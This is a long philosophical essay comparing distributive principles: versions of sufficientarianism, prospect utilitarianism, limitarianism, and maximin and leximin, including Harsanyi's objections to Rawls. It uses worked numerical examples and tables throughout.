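
In 2007 Paula Casal, a critic of sufficientarianism, divided the view into two theses. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to reach the threshold. The negative thesis is that principles such as equality and priority no longer apply among people who have enough. Frankfurt accepted both. Some writers interpret the negative thesis as still allowing us to prefer larger benefits to smaller ones above the threshold. Others hold that people with enough have no further claims of justice. Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with a "shift thesis", on which our reasons for benefiting people change but do not disappear once they have enough.

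Neither thesis determines a ranking. The table shows four rankings that sufficientarians could use, where θ (theta) is the threshold, set at 10 in the examples. The third uses square roots to give priority to the worse off, and the fourth gives each unit above the threshold a quarter of the weight of a unit below it. The square root and the quarter weight are only illustrations.

| Version | Quantity to maximise | (0, 10) or (1, 9)? | (9, 30) or (10, 11)? | (10, 12) or (10, 30)? |
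|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Number of people with *x*ᵢ ≥ θ | (0, 10) | (10, 11) | Tie |
| Total shortfall | −Σ max(θ − *x*ᵢ, 0) | Tie | (10, 11) | Tie |
| Priority below the threshold only | Σ √min(*x*ᵢ, θ) | (1, 9) | (10, 11) | Tie |
| Shift | Σ [min(*x*ᵢ, θ) + ¼ max(*x*ᵢ − θ, 0)] | Tie | (9, 30) | (10, 30) |

The first comparison shows what is wrong with headcounting. Moving from (1, 9) to (0, 10) takes the last unit from the person with almost nothing and gives it to someone just below the threshold. Headcounting treats this as an improvement, but the Pigou-Dalton condition requires the opposite ranking. The losses can also be much larger than the gain. Cato and Chung (2026) point out in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory* that headcounting ranks (10, 2, 1) above (9, 8, 8), even though moving from the second to the first gives one person a single unit and takes thirteen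 from the other two.

Counting total shortfall removes the incentive to take from the worst off, but an equal reduction in shortfall counts the same for someone at 1 as for someone at 9. Roger Crisp and Robert Huseby therefore favour priority below the threshold. In Crisp's version, benefits to people below the threshold matter more the worse off those people are, the more of them there are, and the larger the benefits are.

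Timmer (2021) still defends headcounting. In a footnote to *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, he distinguishes giving priority to benefits for people below the threshold from giving priority to benefits that lift people over it. He thinks sufficientarians have to accept both and say which takes precedence when they conflict. This is reasonable if the threshold matters in itself, since it would then be odd to hold that crossing it is no more valuable than any other gain of the same size.

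### The Beverly Hills case

The main argument for the negative thesis is an example from Crisp in which we can give fine wine either to ten rich people or to 10,000 super-rich people. Each recipient would gain two units of well-being, and both groups are far above the threshold, which Crisp puts at 25. Crisp thinks we feel no inclination at all to help the rich first, and concludes that priority to the worse off stops once people reach a certain level.

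An ordinary prioritarian would give the wine to the super-rich as well. If the rich are at 80 and the super-rich at 90, the Atkinson function with γ = 2 gives a benefit to a rich person about 1.27 times the weight of the same benefit to a super-rich person. This makes little difference when the super-rich group is a thousand times larger. Only someone who gave the worse off absolute priority would choose the rich.

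Making the groups equal in size gives a fairer test. The prioritarian now favours the rich, whereas Crisp sees no reason to favour either group. But on the same function, a small benefit to a person at 80 counts 1/64 as much as the same benefit to a person at 10, and to a person at 90 it counts 1/81 as much. The difference is about 1/300 of the weight given to the person at 10. I doubt anyone's intuitions about wine are precise enough to distinguish 1/300 from zero, so the example is compatible with a priority that keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

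### Why this threshold?

For any threshold, one can ask why it is not slightly higher or lower. Sufficientarians have proposed several standards for setting it. Huseby appeals to contentment, Crisp to the point at which compassion no longer applies, Martha Nussbaum to a life with dignity, and David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen to freedom from duress. Each standard describes something that matters, but most of these things come in degrees, so the standard alone does not set an exact threshold.

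One reply is that the threshold need not be exact. In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* (2021), Timmer allows a band of levels that are neither clearly enough nor clearly too little. We could treat everyone in the band as below the threshold, put the burden of proof on whoever says otherwise, or leave the matter to officials' discretion. The first option, however, makes the top of the band the new threshold. People can also agree that certain levels are clear cases of deprivation without agreeing on a poverty line, and that agreement is often all a policy needs.

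Timmer's other reply is that sufficientarians are not the only ones who draw sharp boundaries. Rawls gives basic liberties strict priority over equal opportunity, and equal opportunity priority over the distribution of resources, and critics seldom accuse him of fetishizing those boundaries. The comparison is limited, however, because Rawls's boundaries separate different goods, such as liberty and income, while a sufficientarian threshold separates 9.99 from 10 units of the same good.

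A misplaced threshold does more damage under some rankings than others. Suppose the threshold should be 11 but we set it at 10. Under headcounting, a person at 10 then counts as a complete success when she should count as a failure. Under the shift formula, we only undervalue her eleventh unit, by three-quarters of a unit. The objection is therefore much stronger against headcounting than against a change of weight.

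Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, consider how voters could choose the threshold. They prove that some voting rules, including simple majority with an odd number of voters, give nobody a reason to misstate their view if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite. For example, if five people favour thresholds of 6, 8, 10, 14 and 20, majority voting selects 10, and the person who wants 20 gains nothing by asking for 50. Voting is a fair way to settle a figure that a public body needs, but it cannot show that the figure has the moral importance the positive thesis gives it.

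### Indifference above the threshold

Casal's best-known objection is to the negative thesis. In her example, a hospital that has already given every patient enough medicine, food and comfort receives a large donation of spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and films. Its administrators arbitrarily give all the luxuries to a few patients. This seems unfair, even though everyone already had enough. Casal also argues that when a tsunami strikes, the richest should contribute the most to relief. If a progressive tax and a regressive tax would both leave everyone above the threshold, someone who accepts the negative thesis has no reason of justice to prefer the progressive one.

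Huseby's partial answer is that large inequalities can push people below the threshold, because it is harder to be content when many others have far more. Knight accepts this but notes that the same reasoning would favour inequality if a more unequal distribution would bring more people up to the threshold. And a patient may be quite content in her ward and still have been treated unfairly over the films.

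The more effective answer is to drop the negative thesis. Timmer points out that a sufficientarian can apply any principle above the threshold, including equality, priority or maximizing the sum. Knight adds that most contemporary sufficientarians already leave room for this. They hold that getting people to the threshold, or as close as possible, comes first, and that other aims apply only when this one does not settle the matter. Philosophers call such an aim lexically prior, because the ordering works like a dictionary's, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The administrators would then be wrong because of whichever principle applies above the threshold, and sufficiency itself would still not bear on the films.

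### Excessive demands below it

Lexical priority also faces what Knight calls the excessiveness objection. Knight distinguishes four forms of it, which concern the size of benefits, the number of people who benefit, responsibility and desert, and the distribution above the threshold. Knight's threshold is 100. The following cases, which illustrate the four forms, are my own.

If the threshold is 100 and reaching it has absolute priority, raising one person from 99 to 100 takes precedence over raising another from 100 to 1,000, or a million people from 100 to 200. If someone keeps falling to 99 because he gambles, the obligation to restore him to 100 outranks everyone else's claims each time. And (100, 101, 998) ranks above (99, 550, 550), which has the same total, because one unit of shortfall outweighs any amount of inequality among people who have enough.

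Crisp accepts results of the first two kinds, and thinks they are less implausible once we recognise that compassion ends at the threshold. Huseby calls the difficulty "the problem of waste" and replies that egalitarianism, absolute priority for the worst off and the difference principle are wasteful too. This reply helps only against rivals that are equally absolute, because a prioritarian with a finite γ, or a pluralist who gives equality moderate weight, will let the million people have their benefit.

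Knight recommends that sufficientarians give the threshold extra weight without making it lexically prior. Under the shift formula, which is one way to do this, a unit below the threshold counts as much as four units above it, so the gain to the person who would rise to 1,000 outweighs the gain to the person at 99. But Knight also notes that weighted sufficientarians have more to specify than prioritarians, who need only one curve. Weighted sufficientarians need a threshold, a curve or other principle on each side of it, and a rate of exchange between the two sides.

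### What makes sufficiency distinct

A sufficientarian who has given up the negative thesis and lexical priority should explain how she differs from a prioritarian. Timmer does so with a definition made of three claims.

- The priority claim is that we have non-instrumental reasons to put benefits in some ranges ahead of benefits in others.
- The continuum claim is that at least two of those ranges lie on the same scale, such as amounts of money.
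- The deficiency claim is that the lower a range is on its scale, the more priority it has.

Prioritarians and strict egalitarians reject the first claim. They can agree that some range of incomes is important, but only because of what it does for priority or equality. Rawls accepts the first claim, but his theory doesn't satisfy the second because it ranks liberties, opportunities and resources, which lie on different scales. The third claim excludes the view that people above the threshold take priority over those below it, which Timmer cannot think of a good reason to hold.

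Headcounting is a borderline case. It counts only how many people reach the threshold, so if nobody below the threshold can reach it, headcounting gives no weight to helping them. Timmer replies that headcounters are still trying to eliminate deficiency and turn to other benefits only when they cannot. That is a fair description of their motive, but their rule still favours letting two people fall to 2 and 1 so that a third can reach 10.

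The shift view passes Timmer's test, yet its ranking can be prioritarian. In the table, it gives one weight to every unit below the threshold and a lower weight to every unit above it. If the weights also fall steadily within each range, the ranking satisfies all five conditions that define prioritarian rankings. The threshold then appears only as a kink in the curve, where the weight of a further unit suddenly drops. Prioritarians do not usually use such curves, but their formula allows them. Timmer's definition therefore classifies people by their reasons, and two people it classifies differently may rank every distribution alike. Headcounting and lexical priority do produce rankings that differ from prioritarian ones, but they are also the versions that face the most serious objections.

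### Thresholds as bounds

Axelsen and Shields suggest treating the threshold as a limit on which claims are matters of justice, instead of as a way of weighing claims. Casal's examples then lose their force, much as a foreigner's need has little force against Nagel's statism, which limits distributive justice to members of the same state. If the patients' claims to luxuries are outside justice, the administrators have committed no injustice, though their conduct may be wrong in other ways.

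On this proposal, sufficiency is compatible with the other patterns. An egalitarian or a prioritarian could accept the bound and keep her own rule for everything inside it. Axelsen and Shields even find the negative thesis incoherent as a view about weighing claims, because saying that justice requires nothing further is not a way of weighing claims.

The arithmetic supports them, provided that the bound excludes benefits above the threshold rather than the people who have them. A statist can delete foreigners' numbers from the list, but deleting everyone who has enough would be a mistake. With square-root weights, (4, 9) scores 2 + 3 = 5. If the second person rose to the threshold of 10 and we removed her, the score would fall to 2, even though she is better off. We can avoid this by treating every level above 10 as 10, and then apply any pattern to the capped levels. For example, (12, 500)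 becomes (10, 10), which has no inequality, and (9, 500) becomes (9, 10), which has a gap of 1. Adding up the capped levels gives the same ranking as minimising total shortfall, and adding up their square roots gives priority below the threshold only. Two of the four versions in the table are therefore the sum and priority, applied to capped levels.

A bound still needs a justification, and one possibility is that people stop benefiting from the good beyond a certain amount. Suppose nobody benefits from more than 100 units of vitamin K. Then a gap between people with 100 and 200 units doesn't matter to justice, although a much smaller gap between people with 99 and 100 does. If a disaster left some people short, it would not matter which people with more than 100 units gave up their surplus, so the tsunami objection fails for vitamins. Some philosophers think that happiness and autonomy also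 have a maximum. But more resources can nearly always make people somewhat healthier or safer, as Axelsen and Shields admit. And where people do stop benefiting from a good, a prioritarian can also stop at that point without appealing to sufficiency.

The other possibility is that benefits above the threshold are still good for a person, but justice doesn't require them. Nussbaum, for instance, can accept that a flourishing person could be healthier while denying that she must be healthier to flourish. This argument is more promising because it doesn't assume that extra health is worthless. But it requires a reason why other people owe her a flourishing life and nothing more. Someone moved by the hospital example will ask for that reason, and calling the threshold a bound doesn't provide one.

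### Prospect utilitarianism and continuity

In 2017 Hun Chung proposed "prospect utilitarianism" as a way to keep the attractions of sufficiency without using it as a pattern. The theory ranks outcomes by total well-being, but assumes that each person has a threshold, the amount of resources she needs to function adequately as a normal human being. Resources do more good the closer she is to that threshold, on either side, and losses below it hurt more than equal gains above it help. Chung takes the shape of this relationship between resources and well-being from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people respond to gains and losses. In Frankfurt's example, maximising total well-being then means bringing as many people as possible up to the threshold.

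Davies (2022), in *The Prospects for ‘Prospect Utilitarianism’*, objects that prospect utilitarianism favours the better off among people who are below their thresholds. Suppose that, without help, Josiah will function less than adequately and Kate will die. The same resources could bring Josiah close to his threshold or bring Kate up to Josiah's current level. If the threshold is 10 units of resources, and well-being below it is the square of a person's resources, four units would take Josiah from 4 to 8, a gain of 48 in well-being, or Kate from 0 to 4, a gain of 16. Prospect utilitarianism therefore directs us to help Josiah.

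Davies also defends sufficientarians against Chung's claim that priority below the threshold would require dividing the medicine equally and letting everyone die. Davies argues that sufficientarians distribute benefits, and that medicine is only a means to those benefits. Five units each would save eight patients, while four would do little or nothing for a patient who will die anyway. Cato and Chung answer that Crisp and Huseby admitted their own views can waste resources on tiny benefits. Cato and Chung then construct a formula that does save the eight. It adds up priority-weighted shortfalls and subtracts a further fixed penalty for each person below the threshold, which amounts to a bonus for crossing it.

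The bonus for crossing the threshold has to be large. With square-root weights on the units of medicine and a threshold of 5, saving eight people leaves two at 0, a weighted shortfall of 2 × √5, or about 4.47. Saving seven and dividing the last five units among the other three leaves a shortfall of about 2.83. The formula therefore favors saving the eighth person only if crossing the threshold is worth more than 1.64 in itself, nearly three-quarters of the value of going all the way from 0 to 5. Cato and Chung rightly object that a sufficientarian who picks the bonus to get this result is assuming the answer.

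But the bonus is needed only because the formula treats every unit of medicine as though it did some good. If the units measured well-being, giving each of the ten people four would leave them all alive and close to the threshold. Once we count what the medicine does for people, priority below the threshold saves eight of them without a bonus. Davies has the stronger argument on this point.

Chung objected that sufficientarian rankings violate continuity, the principle that outcomes nearly alike in well-being should be nearly equal in value. Davies accepted this but thought it harmless, because two outcomes may be almost identical in well-being and still differ in something else that matters, such as whether people chose their own lives. He therefore rejected continuity for well-being alone and kept a broader principle, that outcomes nearly alike in *every* relevant respect should be nearly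 equal in value.

Cato and Chung prove that the principle Davies rejected is equivalent to welfarism, the view that only well-being matters, combined with the broader continuity principle that he accepts. His example of autonomy counts against welfarism but not against the broader principle. They also prove that headcounting violates the broader principle, however many goods are used to decide who has enough. Suppose we first count the people with enough autonomy and use total well-being only to break ties. Two people exactly at the autonomy threshold then outrank two others with the same autonomy and less well-being. If the first pair's autonomy falls even slightly, the order reverses.

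Nielsen has suggested that such jumps are natural because goods like autonomy can be complete. Cato and Chung reply that a good can reach its maximum without a jump, as autonomy would if it rose steadily with resources and then levelled off. They favor continuity because we can measure well-being only roughly, and a small error may reverse a ranking that has jumps.

Their conclusion that every sufficientarian has to accept discontinuity is too strong. Their own formula is continuous when the bonus for crossing the threshold is zero. Minimising total shortfall is also continuous, and so is the shift formula, in which the weight of a benefit changes abruptly at the threshold but the value of an outcome does not. Discontinuity comes from headcounting, bonuses and lexical priority. For example, if the threshold is 10, sufficiency comes first and the total breaks ties, then (10, 30) ranks above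 (10, 12), but (9.99, 30) ranks below (10, 12).

### Which conditions lead to a threshold

Economists have also looked for general conditions that only a sufficientarian ranking satisfies. *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) shows that three conditions together single out headcounting. Two are familiar, anonymity (which economists often call symmetry) and separability. The third, "sufficientarian judgment", applies when everyone starts at the same level. If a change to one person then makes things worse, no further change to someone else can make things better.

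These conditions produce a threshold. Suppose everyone is at 12 and one person's fall to 9 makes things worse. By the third condition, raising another person from 12 to 500 is then no improvement. Under separability, this holds whatever levels other people are at. So if a fall from some level can do harm, a rise from that level can do no good. There can therefore be only two grades, because a person in the middle of three could both fall to a worse grade and rise to a better one. The argument doesn't assume that a threshold exists, but it does require the third condition, and anyone who thinks that a large gain to a person at 12 is worth something will reject that condition.

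Basili and colleagues do without that condition by first grading each person 1 for enough or 0 for not enough, and then ranking distributions. In their grading, more of a good never lowers a person's grade, nobody's grade depends on what others have, and the same standard applies to everyone. They prove that any grading with these three properties is equivalent to a set of thresholds. There can be several thresholds when the currency has more than one component. For example, with health and education each measured in whole steps, a person might have enough if she reaches either (3, 1) or (1, 3). She would then have enough at (3, 2) but not at (2, 2).

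This result requires less than the earlier one because grading people as simply having enough or not already assumes that a single line matters. The grades also do not determine a policy. Basili and colleagues derive several rankings from them, including the headcount, the average distance from the nearest threshold, and a rule that compares the largest distances first. They suggest that officials could use sufficiency to detect a problem and another principle, even an egalitarian or utilitarian one, to decide how to fix it.

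### An upper limit on wealth

It is unclear whether limitarianism, whose best-known defender is Ingrid Robeyns, is a distributive pattern. Its most literal formula would minimise the total held above the limit. With a limit of 100, this formula ranks (100, 100) above (100, 150), so it violates the Pareto condition and counts levelling down as an improvement even when nobody else would get the money. If the numbers stood for well-being, making very happy people less happy would count as an improvement even if it benefited no one. The formula is a pattern in the sense that it ranks lists of numbers, but I know of nobody who would accept it for every good.

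Limitarians usually hold the less strange view that wealth above the limit has no moral weight for its owner when others have claims on it. If the limit is 100, every holding above 100 counts as 100, just as every level above 10 counted as 10 under the bound on sufficiency. Moving 40 units from the richer person to the poorer in (60, 150) produces (100, 110), and the capped total rises from 160 to 200 because the richer person's holding still counts as 100. But if several people are below the limit, the cap alone does not determine which of them should receive the money. That is why critics call the limit redundant. Sufficiency already gives us a reason to give to the poor, and equality gives us a reason to keep the rich from dominating politics.

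Axelsen and Shields reply that limitarianism is distinctive as a bound, since it excludes the claims of the very rich to keep their surplus before any claims are weighed. This bound is hard to defend on the ground that the surplus does its owners no good. They can still use it to buy better health, security and political influence, and that influence is one of the main reasons for wanting a limit. Robeyns now argues instead that such wealth has no public or political value, which avoids the difficulty but is an argument specifically about money and public life.

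The capped form of limitarianism also seems to pass Timmer's test for sufficientarianism, because it divides a single scale into two ranges and gives priority to benefits in the lower one. This result is odd, since someone just below the limit may own several houses, and nobody would ordinarily call them deprived.

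## Maximin and leximin

Maximin ranks distributions by the level of the worst-off person and ignores everyone else's. It therefore ranks (5, 5) above (4, 100), and ranks (5, 5) and (5, 9) as equally good. Unlike sufficiency, which gives special importance to people below a fixed line, maximin gives priority to the worst-off person however high or low that person's level is.

Maximin ranks (5, 5) and (5, 9) as equally good, which is hard to defend because moving from the first to the second helps one person and harms nobody. It also implies that levelling down doesn't make an outcome worse, even when it means blinding the sighted.

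Leximin, short for "lexical maximin", breaks such ties. It compares two distributions by their lowest levels and, if those are equal, by their second lowest, then their third lowest, and so on. It therefore ranks (5, 9) above (5, 5), and two distributions tie only if they contain exactly the same numbers, in any order.

| Condition | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto | Only when everyone gains | Yes |
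| Pigou-Dalton | Only when the lowest level rises | Yes |
| Separability | No | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | No |

Maximin fails separability because its ranking of two options can depend on the level of a person who is equally well off in both. It ranks (7, 7, 8) above (5, 9, 8), but it ranks (7, 7, 3) and (5, 9, 3) equally. Leximin fails continuity, as Bosmans and Ooghe (2013) note in *A characterization of maximin*. It ranks (5, 9) above (5, 5), but reducing the first person's level in (5, 9) by any amount, even to 4.99, reverses the ranking.

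### From two people to everyone

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond proposed a condition for conflicts between two people. Suppose one person is worse off than the other in both of two options, and the choice affects nobody else. If each person does better in a different option, the option that is better for the worse-off person is at least as good as the other. Moving from (2, 100) to (3, 4) therefore makes things no worse, although one person gains 1 unit and the other loses 96. Unlike Pigou-Dalton, Hammond's condition covers any loss that leaves the better-off person ahead.

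Given separability, anyone who ranks (3, 4) at least as high as (2, 100) in a society of two must still do so when we add a million other people whose levels are the same in both options. Hammond built this extension into his condition, so *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) does not need to assume separability separately. It proves that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies a slightly stronger version of Hammond's condition together with anonymity, Pareto and a requirement that the ranking of two options not depend on any third.

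The comparison between (2, 3, 3, 3) and (1, 100, 100, 100) shows how the proof works.

1. Start from (1, 100, 100, 100). Raise the first person to 1.2 and lower the second to 2.9. By Hammond's condition, (1.2, 2.9, 100, 100) is at least as good.
2. Raise the first person to 1.4 and lower the third to 2.9. By the same condition, (1.4, 2.9, 2.9, 100) is at least as good again.
3. Raise the first person to 1.6 and lower the fourth to 2.9, which gives (1.6, 2.9, 2.9, 2.9).
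4. Everyone is better off in (2, 3, 3, 3), so by Pareto it is better than the distribution in step 3.
5. It is therefore also better than (1, 100, 100, 100).

The same argument works with a million people at 100 instead of three people, but it needs more steps and smaller gains. When different people are worst off in the two options, anonymity lets us first put both lists in ascending order. If the lowest levels are equal, we leave those people where they are and apply the same steps to the rest, which gives leximin's tie-breaking rule.

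Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, found that this extension from pairs to whole societies holds quite generally. If choices are equitable in some sense whenever only two people have a stake, then under similar assumptions every choice must be equitable in the same sense.

The economist Amartya Sen thought the weakest part of the case for leximin was the step from two-person conflicts to larger groups. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, he found it reasonable for the worse-off of two people to prevail when we know nothing about the sizes of their gains and losses, but he doubted that one person's interests should prevail against everyone else's in a community of a billion. Suppose the worst-off person would gain 3 units and two others would each lose 2. Judged by the sum, her gain outweighs either loss alone but not both together, so the fact that she should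 prevail against each person separately doesn't show that she should prevail against both.

Prioritarians and utilitarians can avoid the result without giving up separability, because they already reject Hammond's condition for two people. In step 1, the worst-off person gains 0.2 and someone else loses 97.1. Anyone who thinks that loss is too large for so small a gain can reject this step.

D'Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin without Hammond's condition, assuming instead that we can compare people's levels but not their gains and losses. Only the order of the levels then has meaning, so we must judge the choice between (1, 100) and (2, 3) the same way as the choice between (1, 61) and (50, 60). In both, moving from the first option to the second raises the worse-off person and lowers the better-off person without changing which of them is worse off. Given anonymity, Pareto and separability,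 either the worse-off person takes priority in every such conflict or the better-off person does. Ruling out the second possibility leaves leximin. If we can compare gains and losses but not levels, similar conditions lead to ranking distributions by their sum.

The argument should persuade only someone who thinks we can tell who is worse off but never whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. D'Aspremont and Gevers think that once we allow comparisons between people, it is natural to allow both kinds. But Tungodden (1999), in *Hammond Equity*, derives leximin from a much weaker condition on two-person conflicts and concludes that neither built-in separability nor anything like a restriction to comparing levels is essential.

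Bosmans and Ooghe prove that maximin is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond's condition, anonymity, continuity and the weak form of Pareto, which applies only when everyone gains. Someone who accepts Hammond's condition therefore has to choose between continuity and the stronger form of Pareto.

### The limit of ever stronger priority

Maximin also lies at the end of the Atkinson family of prioritarian rankings, where γ measures the strength of the priority. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, gives a formula that shows why. With *a* equal to γ − 1 and greater than zero, it is

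W = (*x*₁^(−*a*) + *x*₂^(−*a*) + … + *x*ₙ^(−*a*))^(−1/*a*)

As *a* grows, the term for the lowest level makes up more and more of the sum, so W approaches that level. For (4, 16), W is 3.2 when *a* is 1, 3.88 when *a* is 2 and 3.999 when *a* is 5.

As γ rises, the value approaches the minimum, but the ranking approaches leximin. Every finite γ ranks (5, 9) above (5, 5), and for any two distributions that are not reorderings of the same numbers, a high enough γ ranks them as leximin does.

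At the limit, any trade-off between the worst-off person and the rest disappears. The next table shows how many people would have to fall from 100 to 3 to outweigh one person's rise from 1 to 2.

| Strength of priority | People needed |
|---|---|
| γ = 0 (the sum) | 1 |
| γ = 2 | 2 |
| γ = 3 | 7 |
| γ = 5 | 76 |
| γ = 10 | 19,645 |
| Maximin or leximin | No number is enough |

A prioritarian with γ = 2 therefore ranks (1, 100, 100, 100) above (2, 3, 3, 3), and one with γ = 3 ranks it below. With γ = 3, the ranking reverses if at least seven people, rather than three, have 100 in the first distribution and 3 in the second. Under maximin, the second distribution is better even if a billion people have 3 instead of 100. It would still be better if it raised the first person only to 1.000001, as long as everyone else stayed above her. Arrow's example is a medical procedure that keeps people barely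 alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty.

Rawls replied that such cases would not arise in practice because the prospects of different groups are "close-knit", so that raising the expectations of the better off continually improves the position of the worst off. Arrow thinks this is plainly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He adds that if everyone's satisfaction rose together, maximin and maximizing the sum of satisfaction would lead to the same policies, and there would be little reason to argue about the two principles.

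### Two rules called maximin

Arrow's formula was originally about risk. He imagined someone judging a policy as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with *a* measuring how strongly she dislikes risk. As *a* increases without limit, she comes to consider only the worst position she might end up in. This is maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which ranks a person's options by their worst possible outcomes, whereas the distributive rule ranks distributions by the level of the worst-off person.

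The same list, such as (1, 100), can represent an option under uncertainty, where one person will get either 1 or 100, or a distribution, where one person gets 1 and another gets 100. People can accept a rule for one kind of case without accepting it for the other. A mountaineer who takes great risks with her own life may still think that society should put the worst off first.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls connected maximin as a decision rule with maximin as a distributive rule. He imagined people choosing principles for their society in an "original position", in which they do not know their own talents, wealth or social position. He argued that they would be cautious enough to follow the decision rule, and would therefore choose the distributive rule for income and wealth.

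### Harsanyi's objections

The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar thought experiment to defend utilitarianism. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) attacks both rules. Against the decision rule, he imagines a New Yorker who can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of staying is the poor job, and the worst outcome of flying is death in a crash. Maximin therefore requires her to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be, and it would also forbid her ever to cross a street.

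Harsanyi also argues that people's choices imply probabilities even when they refuse to state any. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if she loses. Your choice implies which result you think is at least as likely as the other. Someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. Harsanyi thinks people in the original position should instead assume an equal chance of occupying each place in society. They would then expect 2.75 from (2, 3, 3, 3) and 75.25 from (1, 100, 100, 100), and would choose the second.

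Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that this disagreement is more about moral ideals than decision theory. Rawls excludes probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assigns equal probabilities to represent impersonality.

The Chicago case is a convincing objection to the decision rule, and it undermines any argument that derives the distributive rule from that rule. But it doesn't refute the distributive rule itself, because the New Yorker accepts a small risk in return for a large benefit to herself, whereas the person at 1 in (1, 100, 100, 100) gains nothing from the others having 100.

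Harsanyi objects separately to maximin as a distributive rule, but his best-known objection is the least successful. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi says that maximin requires giving the drug to B, the less fortunate of the two. But whoever goes without it will die. If we measure what each patient has to look forward to, with 40 for A's recovery and 1 for B's extra months, treating A gives (40, 0) and treating B gives (0, 1). The lowest level is 0 either way, so maximin ranks the options equally and leximin ranks treating A higher. Harsanyi's conclusion follows only if B would be worse off than A even if A died, perhaps because B's whole life had gone much worse.

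Two other cases avoid this problem. In one, society can either teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent or give someone with a severe intellectual disability training that would help him only slightly. If the options are (90, 10) and (60, 11), maximin selects the training. In the other, a treatment would help a similarly disabled person very slightly, but it is so expensive that many other people would have to go without higher education. Maximin requires the treatment no matter how many people would have to go without.

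Harsanyi's last case concerns saving for future generations. If technology will make later generations richer anyway, saving takes from poorer generations to give to richer ones, so maximin recommends no net saving. Harsanyi admits that utilitarianism, as people usually interpret it, has the opposite fault of demanding too much saving. Frank Ramsey's calculations suggested that it could require a society to save more than half its income.

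Rawls defended such priority by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi answers that denying someone resources he has no prior right to does not use him as a means. If it did, he adds, refusing to meet an important need of A's in order to meet a trivial need of B's would be a worse violation.

### Rawls's reasons and limits

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the distributive criterion and the decision rule "two very different things" and defends the first independently of the second. One of his reasons is that maximin requires less information. A government must identify the worst-off group and work out what would help it, but need not add up everyone's gains and losses. Another is that maximising the average can require people to accept poorer prospects for their whole lives so that others who are already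 better off can have more.

Harsanyi grants the practical advantage and accepts maximin as an approximation in the theory of taxation. If a study based on maximin finds that the top rate of income tax should be 50 per cent, a utilitarian can infer that it should be no higher and perhaps a little lower. Rawls's other reason is less decisive, because maximin can also require large sacrifices. In the move to (2, 3, 3, 3), three people fall from 100 to 3, although each still has more than the person they help.

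Rawls also limited the criterion's use. He did not apply it to how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat its students, because "maximin is a macro not a micro principle". He also did not use it to determine how much one generation should save for the next. Harsanyi calls the restriction to macro cases "singularly inept". He argues that an example with two patients could be changed to involve several hundred thousand, and Rawls would have to say at what number of people morality changes.

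That reply partly misses the point, because Rawls restricts the site of justice to the basic structure, and this restriction requires no magic number. But a national policy on which patients to treat first looks much like an institution, and Harsanyi can restate his cases as choices between such policies.

Rawls's choice of currency gives him more protection. If the currency is income and similar goods, a disability does not by itself make someone worst off, so Harsanyi's disabled people would not automatically come first. But Arrow illustrates the drawback with a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. Measured by income alone, he is as well off as a healthy person who earns the same. These limits protect Rawls's theory but not maximin in general, so someone who applies maximin to health or well-being has to accept Harsanyi's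 conclusions or answer them another way.

Rawls later relied more on reciprocity, the idea that the better off should not gain at the expense of the worse off. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, finds a gap in the argument from reciprocity. Suppose the high taxes needed for equality leave little incentive to work, so the worse off and better off groups would have incomes of (10, 10). Lower taxes would lead gradually to (20, 30), and still lower taxes to (17, 45). Rawls begins at equality, moves on while both groups gain, and stops at (20, 30). But nothing requires society to consider the options in that order. Going straight from (10, 10) to (17, 45) also benefits both groups, and a change from there to (20, 30) would harm the better off. Mutual advantage over equality therefore doesn't decide between (20, 30) and (17, 45). Otsuka thinks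 a different conception of reciprocity can, one that takes into account how much better or worse off particular people could have been.

### Differences from equality and sufficiency

Under maximin, inequality is not bad in itself. The distribution (6, 1,000) is better than (5, 5) because the worst-off person has one unit more. Levelling down is never an improvement, because it does not give the worst-off person more. When a fixed total is to be divided, maximin requires equal shares, because any unequal division would leave someone below the average. In general, an unequal distribution is better under maximin than an equal one only if everyone has more.

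Helping the worse off can increase inequality. Bosmans and Ooghe compare the distributions (10, 100, 1,000, 1,000) and (11, 11, 1,000, 1,000). Maximin and leximin rank the second distribution above the first, although its Gini coefficient is higher (0.49 rather than 0.46). The first person gains 1 unit, but the second person falls much further behind the two at the top.

Unlike sufficiency, maximin gives priority to the worst-off person however well off she is. It ranks (101, 102) above (100, 1,000) even if 10 is enough for a good life. It also gives no weight to reaching a threshold. If 10 is enough, maximin ranks (3, 3, 3), in which nobody has enough, above (2, 10, 10), in which two people do. Headcounting, which compares distributions by how many people have enough, gives the opposite ranking.

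For incomes, the main rival to maximin that Rawls considered was restricted utility, which maximises the average provided that nobody falls below a social minimum. If that minimum is 15 and the two groups are the same size, restricted utility selects (17, 45), with an average of 31, over (20, 30), with an average of 25. Once the worse-off group is above the minimum, its gains count no more than anyone else's, whereas maximin still gives them priority.

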